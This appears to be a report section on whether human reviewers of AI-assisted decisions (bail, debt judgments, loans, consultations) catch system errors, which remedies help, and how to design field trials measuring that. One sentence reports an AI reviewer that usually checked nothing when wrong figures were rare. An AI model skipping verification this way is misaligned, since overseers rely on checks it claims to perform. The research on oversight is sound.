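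Explanations seem to help when they make checking easier. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes work by Vasconcelos and colleagues, who treat reading an explanation as a trade-off between effort and benefit and find that explanations reduce over-reliance when they are easy to understand. This fits the incentive account. The judge in the earlier example needed five minutes for a check and found it worthwhile only if the system erred in more than about 7 per cent of cases. If an explanation cuts the check to one minute, that threshold falls to 1.4 per cent. A list of 40 weighted factors won't shorten the check, but a link to the relevant payslip might, as the highlighted passages did for the law students who reviewed debt claims.

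Another approach breaks the advice into steps that people can examine separately. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025) found that this could help on hard tasks where the AI's advice was misleading, especially when people explicitly considered the intermediate steps. It did not help consistently, and seeing the steps may also lower people's trust in correct advice.

### Coarser signals

A less precise signal gives reviewers more reason to think for themselves. Dell'Acqua modeled this argument in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* and tested it on 181 professional recruiters who reviewed 44 résumés. In the model, as in the incentive account, a better algorithm can make joint decisions worse because people put in less effort.

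Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, also simplified the AI's output, but for nearly the opposite purpose. They asked 149 loan specialists to approve or deny 50 real loan applications each, with a bonus of ten cents for each correct decision. For some applications, the specialists saw the AI's estimate of the chance of repayment, and for others they saw only whether that estimate was above a threshold.

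| What the specialists saw besides the application | Right decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 68% |
| The AI's full estimate | 70% |
| Whether it was above 30% | 69% |
| Whether it was above 50% | 74% |
| Whether it was above 70% | 67% |

With the line at 50 per cent, specialists also decided about 7 per cent faster than with the full estimate. The AI alone would have been right 82 per cent of the time, and approving everyone would have been right 66 per cent of the time.

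It may seem odd that people decide better with less information. Dreyfuss and Hoong's explanation uses a standard model of how people combine evidence:

odds of repayment = prior odds × own evidence × (AI's evidence)^α

A perfectly rational person has an α of 1. A higher α means giving the AI too much weight, and a lower one means giving it too little. Suppose the prior odds and the application together make repayment half as likely as default (odds of 0.5), while the AI's evidence favours repayment by 3 to 1. The combined odds are 1.5, so the specialist should approve the loan. A specialist with an α of 0.5 arrives at odds of 0.87 and denies it. Now suppose the screen shows only "above 50", a message that covers both strong and marginal cases and favours repayment by 9 to 1 on average. The same specialist then arrives at odds of 1.5 and approves.

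The coarser signal therefore worked by making people follow the AI more. That helped here because the specialists had no useful information that the AI lacked, so departing from its recommendation was a mistake on average. Following the AI more would be the wrong goal for a judge who can see something important that the tool doesn't use. In theory, a well-placed cutoff can also help people who give the AI too much weight, but this experiment couldn't test that.

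Dreyfuss and Hoong also varied whether specialists saw the application or the AI's output first, and found no systematic effect on their decisions. In *First Impressions* (2026), by contrast, AI summaries of customer reviews influenced people most when people saw them before the reviews. The order seems to matter less for people who already have a routine for judging a case, so changing it is less likely to help them.

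A sharp cutoff also has a drawback, because it treats a 51 per cent estimate like a 99 per cent one but very differently from a 49 per cent one. The cutoff in the mid-Atlantic bail court did much the same.

### Sending people only the doubtful cases

A court could also let the system decide the cases it is confident about and have reviewers spend their time on the rest. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) tested this with fact-checking in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*. First, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each and saw an AI's estimate of the chance that each one was true. They were right 73.5 per cent of the time, almost exactly as often as the AI alone. But when the AI's estimate was 50 per cent, people were right 62 per cent of the time. When it was below 33 per cent or above 69 per cent, they would have done better to follow it.

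Agarwal and colleagues used these results to predict how several arrangements would perform, then tested five of them on new participants. The predictions were all within 1.6 percentage points of the observed results. The best arrangement let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and gave people the rest. Showing people the AI's estimate for those remaining cases made no detectable difference, so an agency could withhold it to prevent them from deferring to it. When people had to decide every case, a three-level signal like a traffic light worked about as well as the exact estimate.

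This arrangement depends on accurate confidence levels. Answers given 90 per cent confidence should be right nine times in ten. The Department for Transport's consultation tool would have failed this test because it assigned near-total confidence to every label.

Two of these remedies have opposite effects on the deferential judge from the example of 1,000 bail cases. That judge catches 20 of the system's 100 errors and wrongly overrides 45 of its 900 right answers. If the judge has to decide before seeing the recommendation, and the effect matches the averages in the meal experiment, the catch rate rises by 19 percentage points and the rate of false overrides by 5.

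Suppose instead that the system decides 700 cases alone and sends the judge the 300 in which its confidence is lowest, which contain 70 of its errors. If the judge's habits don't change, the judge catches 14 of those errors and wrongly overrides about 12 of the 230 correct recommendations.

| Arrangement | Errors caught | False overrides | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge sees every recommendation at once | 20 | 45 | 125 |
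| Judge decides first | 39 | 90 | 151 |
| Judge sees only the 300 doubtful cases | 14 | 12 | 98 |

Deciding first nearly doubles the judge's catch rate but adds 26 errors overall. Sending the judge only the doubtful cases lowers the catch rate but removes 27 errors. The forcing designs broke even in the meal experiment because the AI there was wrong a quarter of the time. In the bail example, the AI is right nine times for every error, so the judge has more chances to override a correct answer. The increase in errors from deciding first depends on the 5-point rise in false overrides, which is uncertain. If false overrides had stayed at 45, deciding first would have reduced total errors to 106.

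Even with fewer errors overall, the people in the other 700 cases may be worse off. Nobody reviews the 30 errors among those cases, even if some would be obvious to anyone who opened the file. Laws that restrict solely automated decisions may also prohibit the arrangement.

### Measures borrowed from other workplaces

Many agencies make staff justify overriding the AI but not agreeing with it, which gives a busy or nervous reviewer a reason to agree. According to Green, agencies already use written reasons and a supervisor's approval for overrides, but researchers still need to evaluate these measures. The closest evidence is unfavourable, since people in Beck and colleagues' experiment missed more errors when they had to do extra typing to reject the AI's figure.

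Requiring reviewers to give reasons when they agree with the AI, as well as when they disagree, would remove the difference in effort between the two. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) lists giving reasons for accepting or rejecting advice among the designs that have reduced over-reliance, but warns that too much friction can harm performance. A judge who spent two minutes writing reasons for each of 1,000 cases would need about 33 hours, and a tired judge could paste the same sentence into every file.

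Planted errors are meant to counter both declining vigilance and weak incentives. Airport security software adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real bags, so that screeners regularly have something to find and managers can measure how much they miss. For work with AI, Yin and colleagues have proposed paying workers to catch planted errors. Anthropic used a planted command to measure how often people refused it, but measuring how often people catch errors doesn't in itself make them catch more.

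In the incentive example, if the system errs in 10 of 1,000 cases, the court would have to add about 65 planted errors before checking became worthwhile for the judge. This assumes that missing a planted error is as bad for the judge as missing a real one. The judge would then spend about 89 hours on checks and catch six real errors. The court would also have to use closed files or reveal each planted error before anyone acted on it, so that nobody is jailed because of a test.

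Planted errors have to be realistic to be informative. Kokje and colleagues checked their participants' attention with pairs showing a man and a woman that the AI had labelled a match. In one experiment, they excluded only two of 80 people for failing too many of these checks. But people can pass such a check and still miss an error that takes some thought to notice. Planted cases should also include right recommendations, because reviewers rewarded only for catching errors can earn the reward by overriding every recommendation.

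Auditing records is cheaper. Green wants agencies to track overrides and look for racial disparities, which an overall rate can hide. Review times can reveal extreme cases, such as a judge who signs a ten-page draft after 20 seconds, but a long review time may only mean that the reviewer left the file open while doing something else. To estimate what share of the system's errors reviewers catch, an agency needs experts to decide a random sample of cases again without seeing the system's output.

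Airports also limit how long a screener watches the X-ray screen at a stretch. Rotating reviewers in the same way might help a clerk who approves routine calculations, since Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands late in a session. But rotation moves people away from a system just as they are learning its faults, and the evidence that it would help people supervise AI is indirect.

Limits on caseloads address the lack of time directly. Court staff in Los Angeles review up to 30,000 debt cases a year at about four minutes each, or 2,000 hours of work. Giving them ten minutes per case, as the law students had, would take 5,000 hours. The experiments described here didn't test how many more errors an agency would catch by paying for the extra 3,000 hours.

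More time may not help if reviewers spend it on the wrong cases. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave small groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 exam answers. Many tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's weaknesses or concentrate on borderline grades. The study collected opinions and design ideas, so it doesn't show which approach catches the most errors.

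Another common suggestion is to add a second opinion. In three randomised experiments, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024, *Does More Advice Help?*) found that people who always saw a second opinion beside the AI's recommendation were less likely to follow the AI when it was wrong, but also more likely to reject its advice when it was right. This is the same trade-off as in the meal experiment.

### Showing that oversight works before deployment

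Green thinks an agency should have to show that its reviewers can do their job before it starts using a system. None of the policies he examined required this. Under his proposal, developers would first run quick experiments with lay people to find out where human review fails and which remedies help. They would then test the most promising design on the professionals who would use it. The agency could use the system only if it passed these tests, and would need a plan for monitoring its staff afterwards, because people's use of a system changes.

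The agency would then publish its case and seek approval from the public or an elected body. Green's model for local government is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to report on a surveillance technology and get the City Council's approval before using it. National agencies could use their existing procedure for inviting comments on new rules. The article in The Parliament Magazine similarly proposes that Europe's AI Act require randomised trials of human oversight for high-risk systems, and keep a system out of use if reviewers can't prevent its biases.

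The obvious objections are cost and delay. Caputo argues that layers of well-meant procedure already cause delay, expense and defensive paperwork at American agencies. The revised air pollution standard, for instance, came with a 200-page preamble, although the law requires a "concise general statement". Caputo's alternative is deference to audited tools. An agency could then reuse one audit across many decisions and would need a new process only when a model changed materially.

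The tests need not be expensive. Dreyfuss and Hoong paid their loan specialists at most about $40 each plus a few dollars in bonuses, or less than $7,000 in total, though the researchers' own time would add a good deal. Delay could be a bigger problem than expense. If a tool would cut errors from 150 to 125 per 1,000 cases, a court with 10,000 cases a year makes 250 avoidable errors each year it waits to use it. But if the tool makes judges worse, waiting prevents errors, and the court can't know which is true without some kind of test.

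Frequent model updates are a harder problem, because a trial of last year's model may not apply to this year's. Agarwal and colleagues partly addressed this by using their earlier data on how people responded to each level of AI confidence. Without recruiting anyone new, they estimated the effect of replacing GPT-4o with a 2026 model, GPT-5.6 Sol. They estimated that the best division of work between people and the new model would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the model decide everything. Their method assumes that people respond to a stated probability in the same way whichever model produced it, and a court would want to check that assumption occasionally.

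Green doubts that training and better screens can fully fix human oversight. He also warns that if reviewers became good at catching a facial recognition system's errors, it would be harder to argue that the police should not use the system at all.

### The people around the reviewer

Most of these remedies focus on the individual reviewer. Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that the quality of oversight depends more on relationships between people. Professionals learn partly by consulting and disagreeing with colleagues, and a confident score or a fluent draft may make them less inclined to ask colleagues. Reviewers also need contact with the people their decisions affect and with developers, who can fix a recurring fault so that staff don't have to correct it case by case.

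Some of the earlier cases support this. No change to the Basque judge's screen would have helped as long as the police kept the answers used to produce the risk score. Luz needed a specialist lawyer's help before her risk level rose. Participants in Faas and colleagues' workshops also wanted to exchange views with other overseers.

Banks's argument is theoretical and doesn't show how much any of these relationships would raise the catch rate. Contact with colleagues may not be enough. It wasn't for Skitka's pairs of students, and a colleague who trusts the system too much can pass that trust on. Contact with developers or the people affected seems more promising, because they may know something about the system or the case that nobody in the office knows.

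## Designing studies of real decisions

Researchers have tried few of these remedies in a working court or ministry. That requires an in-situ study, which examines real decisions by the people who normally make them, in their normal working conditions. To show whether a reviewer works as a safeguard, the study has to measure what share of the system's real errors the reviewer catches, what the reviewer would have decided without the system, and how both change over months.

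To measure how a tool's errors affect judges, researchers need to know how the judges would have decided without it. Suppose a risk score is wrong about 100 defendants, and a judge who sees it decides 50 of those cases correctly. If the judge would have decided 80 correctly without the score, it caused 30 additional errors, but if the judge would have decided only 50 correctly anyway, it caused none. Researchers can't observe the same judge deciding the same case both ways, but a court can run the tool on every case and hide its output in some of them. Researchers can then count how often judges decided correctly when the tool was wrong and its output was hidden.

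*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 trials published since 2023 that compared decisions made with and without an algorithm's help. Only 68 took place in real working conditions, and only 51 measured whether the effect changed as people got used to the algorithm, although people in every trial used it more than once. The median number of decisions per person was 28. These counts are approximate because an AI tool selected the papers and Wang checked only those it selected.

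### Random cases or random judges

The simplest design randomises cases, as Dane County did when staff gave the judge a printout only in even-numbered cases. Strict and lenient judges then appear equally in both groups, so a trial can work with very few judges. But researchers have to assume that seeing a score in one case doesn't affect the judge's decision in the next.

Raji and Liu (2025) dispute that assumption in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*. They argue that people under pressure try to decide consistently, so the design of a trial changes how a judge responds to the score. A judge who sees scores in half of the cases may work out which facts the tool counts and apply the same rule to the other half. Researchers then find little difference between the two halves, even though the scores changed the decisions in both. Or the judge may ignore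 scores that come with only half of the cases, but would have followed them if they had come with every case.

Raji and Liu mainly model the second reaction. Let *J* be the chance that a judge follows a recommendation that differs from their own view, and *s* the share of earlier cases that came with a score:

*J* = *b* + *a* × *s*

If *b* is 0.2 and *a* is 0.4, the judge gives way to the tool 40 per cent of the time when half of the cases have scores and 60 per cent when all of them do. Suppose that following the tool every time would raise the share of defendants who get cash bail by 20 percentage points. A trial that provided scores for a random half of cases would show a rise of 8 points, but the rise would be 12 points if the court used the tool for everyone.

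A trial can also overstate the effect. In another of their models, a judge has limited capacity to act on high-risk warnings and responds less as more appear. A trial that shows the judge only half the warnings therefore makes each one look more influential than it would be if the judge saw them all.

To see how much this could matter, Raji and Liu used the Dane County data to simulate judges who behaved as the models predict. The estimated effect of the score on decisions changed by up to ten times for non-white women and hardly at all for white men. The simulation isn't evidence that real judges behave this way. The data also included only 154 non-white women among 1,891 people, too few for a stable estimate.

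Imai and colleagues tested for spillover between cases in Dane County and found none. But Raji and Liu object that the test reshuffled the order of the cases while keeping the share of cases with printouts the same, so it couldn't detect a habit that depends on that share.

A better test varies the share of each person's cases that involve AI. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Directional AI Advice*, did this at a Chinese hospital, where they offered patients a chatbot to consult before seeing a doctor. They randomly split the doctors into two groups. In the first group, half of each doctor's patients got access to the chatbot, and in the second, none did. If doctors had carried a lesson from one patient to the next, patients without access would have fared differently in the two groups. They didn't, although the chatbot did reduce prescriptions for patients who had access. But only 17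 per cent of patients with access used it, so doctors in the first group met a chatbot user in roughly one visit in twelve. They had far less opportunity to learn from the AI than a judge who sees a score in every second case.

Randomising judges rather than cases avoids spillover between one judge's cases. This works well in large organisations such as Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, which randomised 5,940 customer service agents in the experiment described in *Generative AI in Action* (2026). But in a county with 12 judges, the three strictest might end up in the same group by chance.

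Judges also talk to each other, and one who has no official drafting tool may use ChatGPT anyway. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists such unsanctioned use among the threats to AI trials, along with mid-study model updates. It recommends fixing the model's version, monitoring who uses it, and randomising by groups that reflect how people influence each other. If judges in the same courthouse share clerks and discuss their work, that may mean randomising whole courthouses.

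### Following the same reviewers for months

Wang and Baiocchi propose a staggered design in which some people always have the algorithm, some never do, and others gain or lose it at different times. The table gives invented results for one month near the end of such a trial.

| Group of judges | Right decisions per 100 |
|---|---|
| Never had the score | 85 |
| Saw it for the first time this month | 90 |
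| Have had it all year | 86 |
| Had it until this month | 82 |

The score's immediate effect is to raise the number of right decisions from 85 to 90. A year of use then lowers it to 86, a drop that Wang and Baiocchi call the habituation effect. The overall effect is a gain of 1. Judges whose score was taken away make 3 fewer right decisions than those who never had it, which suggests that they lost some skill.

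A trial with only the first and third groups would show a gain of 1, and the court might conclude that the score hardly matters. The full table suggests that the score helps at first and that the court needs to stop the benefit from wearing off. But the table doesn't show why the benefit wore off. The judges may have started following wrong recommendations or ignoring right ones. Wang and Baiocchi suggest interviewing people to find out, though counting caught errors and false overrides separately would be more direct.

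Randomising cases can hide habituation too. In one of Wang and Baiocchi's models, people defer more the more often they have seen the algorithm, whether or not it is right. If *p* is the share of cases with a recommendation, *μ* the algorithm's accuracy and *β* the long-run rise in deference under constant use, a long trial that randomises cases misestimates the effect on accuracy by

–(1 – *p*)(2*μ* – 1)*β*

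With *p* at 0.5, *μ* at 0.9 and *β* at 0.2, the trial understates the gain in accuracy by 8 percentage points. Under the same model, constant use lowers the catch rate by 20 points, but the trial would show a drop of only 10. The trial therefore understates both the benefit and the cost of deferring to a good algorithm.

The staggered design splits people into many groups, so each group is small. In Wang and Baiocchi's simulations of this model, it needed at least about 175 decision-makers to estimate the overall effect better than randomising cases did when *β* was 0.2, and about 3,700 when *β* was 0.05. Few courts have that many judges. But randomising cases gives no straightforward estimate of habituation or lost skill, so a court that wants to measure those may have to accept a less precise estimate of the overall effect.

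### Varying the score

Researchers can also show every decision-maker a score and vary which score they see. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of this kind at a selective American university in the 2022 admissions round. The researchers built two models to predict an applicant's chance of admission, one from a single past year's data and the other from two years'. The models were about equally accurate, but they gave 73 per cent of the 19,545 applicants different scores on a scale from 1 to 10. For each applicant, admissions officers saw the score from one model, chosen at random, and didn't know which model it came from.

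Applicants with higher displayed scores got in more often, but the officers and the models would often have agreed even if the officers had ignored the scores, because both had the applicants' grades and essays. To isolate the effect of the score, Lee and colleagues took the applicants whose two scores differed and used the random draw to compare those shown with the higher score and those shown with the lower one. The admission rate was about 4.4 per cent with the higher score and 4.0 per cent with the lower, a difference that could be due to chance.

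Lee and colleagues conclude that it made little difference which score the officers saw. Their margin of error allows for a rise of about one percentage point in the chance of admission. Because only 4 per cent of applicants get in, a rise of that size would improve an applicant's chances by a quarter. The experiment rules out the possibility that officers simply follow the score, but not an effect large enough to matter to an applicant.

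Their breakdown by size of disagreement seems to have its signs reversed for half of the applicants. With the signs corrected, the higher score raised admissions by about 2.4 points when the two scores were three steps apart and lowered them by about 4.3 points when they were five steps apart. These effects are too erratic to suggest a habit of following the score.

The officers may have ignored the scores, or they may have used them while discounting small differences. The university presented the scores as a rough guide to where to look first and never used them as a cutoff. A bail recommendation is advice on what to decide, so it might have more influence. The experiment doesn't establish which of the two scores was right, so it can't produce a catch rate, but for the same reason the method suits decisions that have no agreed right answer.

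### Planting errors and recording first thoughts

If researchers plant the errors, they know exactly which outputs are wrong, but the catch rate then depends on which errors they plant. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings that the researchers had made wrong. The experts caught 29 per cent of the two-point errors and 55 per cent of the four-point errors.

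They also seldom acted on their doubts. They revised their own ratings in 21 per cent of the instances with a planted error and 17 per cent of those where the AI was right. A study of a safeguard therefore has to count final decisions, because a judge may doubt a score and still follow it.

Planted errors may also be the wrong kind. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in psychology papers and gave the papers to AI reviewers. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of them omissions. People might be better at catching omissions, but a study that plants only false statements can't test this. Litvak also acknowledges that nobody knows how the planted errors compare with those in real papers.

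Planting errors also makes them more common, which can change how much people check. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports a test in which an AI reviewer learned how often drafts contained a wrong figure. It checked more as that rate rose, and at 2 per cent it usually checked nothing. People may do the same. If a system errs in 1 per cent of cases and researchers plant errors in another 2 per cent, they triple the error rate and may measure more checking than people will do once the study ends.

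Asking reviewers for a first decision before they see the output is the most direct way to learn what they would have decided without it. The 69 participants in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) made a forecast about a municipal task, received advice and then made a final forecast. When the advice came from two AI sources, they still gave about a third of the weight to their own first forecast. But deciding first is also one of the remedies, so requiring it in every case would change the practice being studied. Researchers could instead require it in a random tenth of cases. They could also record discussions, as in Colorado, to learn whether anyone questioned the score.

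### How many errors a study needs

Suppose judges who don't see a tool's wrong recommendations decide 60 per cent of those cases correctly, and researchers want to know if seeing them lowers the rate to 50 per cent. They want an 80 per cent chance of detecting such a fall, using the usual 5 per cent threshold for significance. The number of system errors they need in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 – *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 – *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ – *p*₂)²

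With *p*₁ at 0.6 and *p*₂ at 0.5, *n* is about 384. If the tool errs in 5 per cent of cases, each group needs about 7,700 cases to include that many errors.

This calculation treats every decision as independent, but some judges catch more errors than others. If researchers randomise judges and each one meets *m* errors, they must multiply *n* by 1 + (*m* – 1)*r*, where *r* is the share of the variation that comes from differences between judges. With 20 errors per judge and *r* at 0.05, the multiplier is 1.95.

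| What the researchers face | System errors per group | Cases per group |
|---|---|---|
| Fall from 60% to 50%, independent decisions | 384 | 7,700 |
| The same, with 20 errors per judge | 749 | 15,000 |
| The same as the first row, but the tool errs in 1% of cases | 384 | 38,400 |
| Fall from 60% to 55%, independent decisions | 1,529 | 30,600 |

The second row requires 38 judges per group. A court with fewer judges can't always make up for this with more cases. If *r* is 0.05, a study with fewer than 20 judges per group will never reach the required precision, however many cases they decide. Randomising cases within each judge's list avoids most of this problem. But if that design shows only half of the true fall, as in the model of growing deference, the last row applies and the researchers need four times as many errors.

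### A study for a court

Default judgments in debt cases are a good subject for a first study. The case file shows whether a claim meets the legal requirements, so researchers don't face the selective labels problem. The assistant that Worledge and colleagues built makes seven recommendations per case. Its accuracy on each requirement implies about one wrong recommendation for every two cases, so researchers would need far fewer cases than the table suggests.

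They would still have to find the errors. Worledge and colleagues had three trained law students check each file independently, which took each student about 14 minutes, and used the majority view. Checking the 30,000 requests that Los Angeles may handle in a year this way would take about 21,000 hours. Checking 200 closed files would take about 140 hours and uncover about 100 wrong recommendations.

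Researchers could give those closed files new names, shift the dates, and mix them into the normal flow of work. Each reviewer would get 40 of them over a year, among several hundred live requests. Those 40 files would contain about 20 real errors by the assistant. Reviewers would have their usual four minutes, and nobody's wages would depend on what they decided about an old file. Since the researchers wouldn't have planted any errors, errors would be no more common than usual.

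The study would have three groups of 38 reviewers. The first would use the assistant all year, and the second would work without it while it ran in the background with its output hidden. The third would get it only for the last three months, which would help separate the effect of long use from the effect of anything else that changed that year. Reviewers would get half of the old files in the first three months and half in the last three. At the end, everyone would review one more batch without the assistant, to test whether they had lost skill.

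Los Angeles couldn't supply 114 reviewers because its yearly workload is only about 2,000 hours, so several Californian courts would have to take part. With about ten errors per reviewer in each period, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 12 percentage points or more between two groups in the same period. Most of the errors would concern minor defects, so the result might not apply to the rare defects that should stop a judgment.

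The same three groups would work for studying bail judges, with a narrower definition of error. When court staff fill in the PSA, they may miss a conviction or enter one that belongs to someone else. Researchers could recheck the nine factors in every case and count how often judges decided correctly when an entry was wrong. An independent panel could read the corrected files to assess those decisions. This would measure how well judges catch clerical mistakes, but not how well they spot a correctly calculated score that is wrong about a person. Measuring that requires outcome data, which are slow to collect. Imai and colleagues planned to follow defendants for two years after assigning their cases, and a county could rewrite its framework in that time.

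### A study for a policy office

If an official gives a minister a poor account of a public consultation, no later event will show it. Researchers can still use the method from the admissions experiment to find out whether the tool changed the advice. They would produce two AI summaries of the same responses, using settings that had done equally well in a blind test. Two officials would then each write a short note recommending that the minister keep, amend or drop the proposal.

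Officials disagree even when they read the same thing, so in half of the pairs both officials would get the same summary, and in the other half the two would get different ones. Suppose pairs with the same summary make different recommendations 20 per cent of the time, and pairs with different summaries 35 per cent. The extra 15 points would come from the choice of summary. Detecting that difference takes about 135 pairs in each half, or 540 notes in all. A single department would struggle to produce so many, but the British government runs about 600 consultations a year, and many ask several questions.

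To measure a catch rate as well, researchers need to define an error. Three specialists who hadn't seen the summaries could read all the responses to some of the smaller consultations and list the points a minister should hear. Each of those points missing from a summary would count as a system error, and an official whose note included the point would have caught the error. A third set of officials, working from the responses alone, would show how many of the listed points people find without the tool. Repeating the exercise with the same officials nine months later would show whether they had come to rely on the summaries more.

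In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted social science, three experts assessed 280 studies against a written standard without knowing how each had been produced. The researchers counted it as a success when the human supervisor had refused to approve a flawed study. In a policy study, an official who sends a summary back instead of correcting it should get the same credit. The experts' agreement (kappa) was 0.67, well above chance but far from complete. A policy study should therefore report its catch rate twice, once for the points that all three specialists listed and once for those that only two did.

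### Consent, due process and records

Planting errors only in closed cases protects defendants and claimants, but using test files still means deceiving staff to some extent. Reviewers should know beforehand that their work will include test files, though not which ones, and the court should promise not to discipline them based on the results. Otherwise the study could make reviewers the kind of scapegoat that Elish describes.

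Consent is simpler outside the courts. In a semester-long experiment on AI-drafted feedback, described in *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (2026), the 11 teaching assistants and the participating students all gave informed consent. A defendant waiting for a bail decision cannot freely refuse. The justification for a bail trial therefore has to be that nobody knows which group will do better, and an independent board should be able to stop the trial once that becomes clear.

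Lee and colleagues relied on a similar argument. They thought it would be wrong to give an applicant a score from a model they knew to be worse, so they chose two models that seemed equally defensible. One had done slightly better in testing, but they thought its older data might make it less reliable in the new year. They accept that the design had real consequences for applicants whose lower score was shown.

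Hiding a recommendation raises a due process problem. If the hidden score favours release, the defence lawyer has good reason to want it. But a lawyer who had it at the hearing would quote it to the judge, and the study would lose its group without scores. The court could disclose the score right after the hearing, in time for a review of the decision. Researchers who find a wrong entry in a live case, or a debt judgment the court should have refused, should report it at once, even if this disrupts the study.

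For each case, researchers also need the version of the tool, what the reviewer saw on the screen and when, and the final decision. A vendor may hold some of these records, so a court should secure access to them in its contract before it starts using the tool. Raji and Liu could run their simulation only because the Dane County data are public.

Judges may worry that someone will publish their individual catch rates. A study of this size wouldn't justify publishing them, because if a judge catches 12 errors out of 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to 80 per cent.
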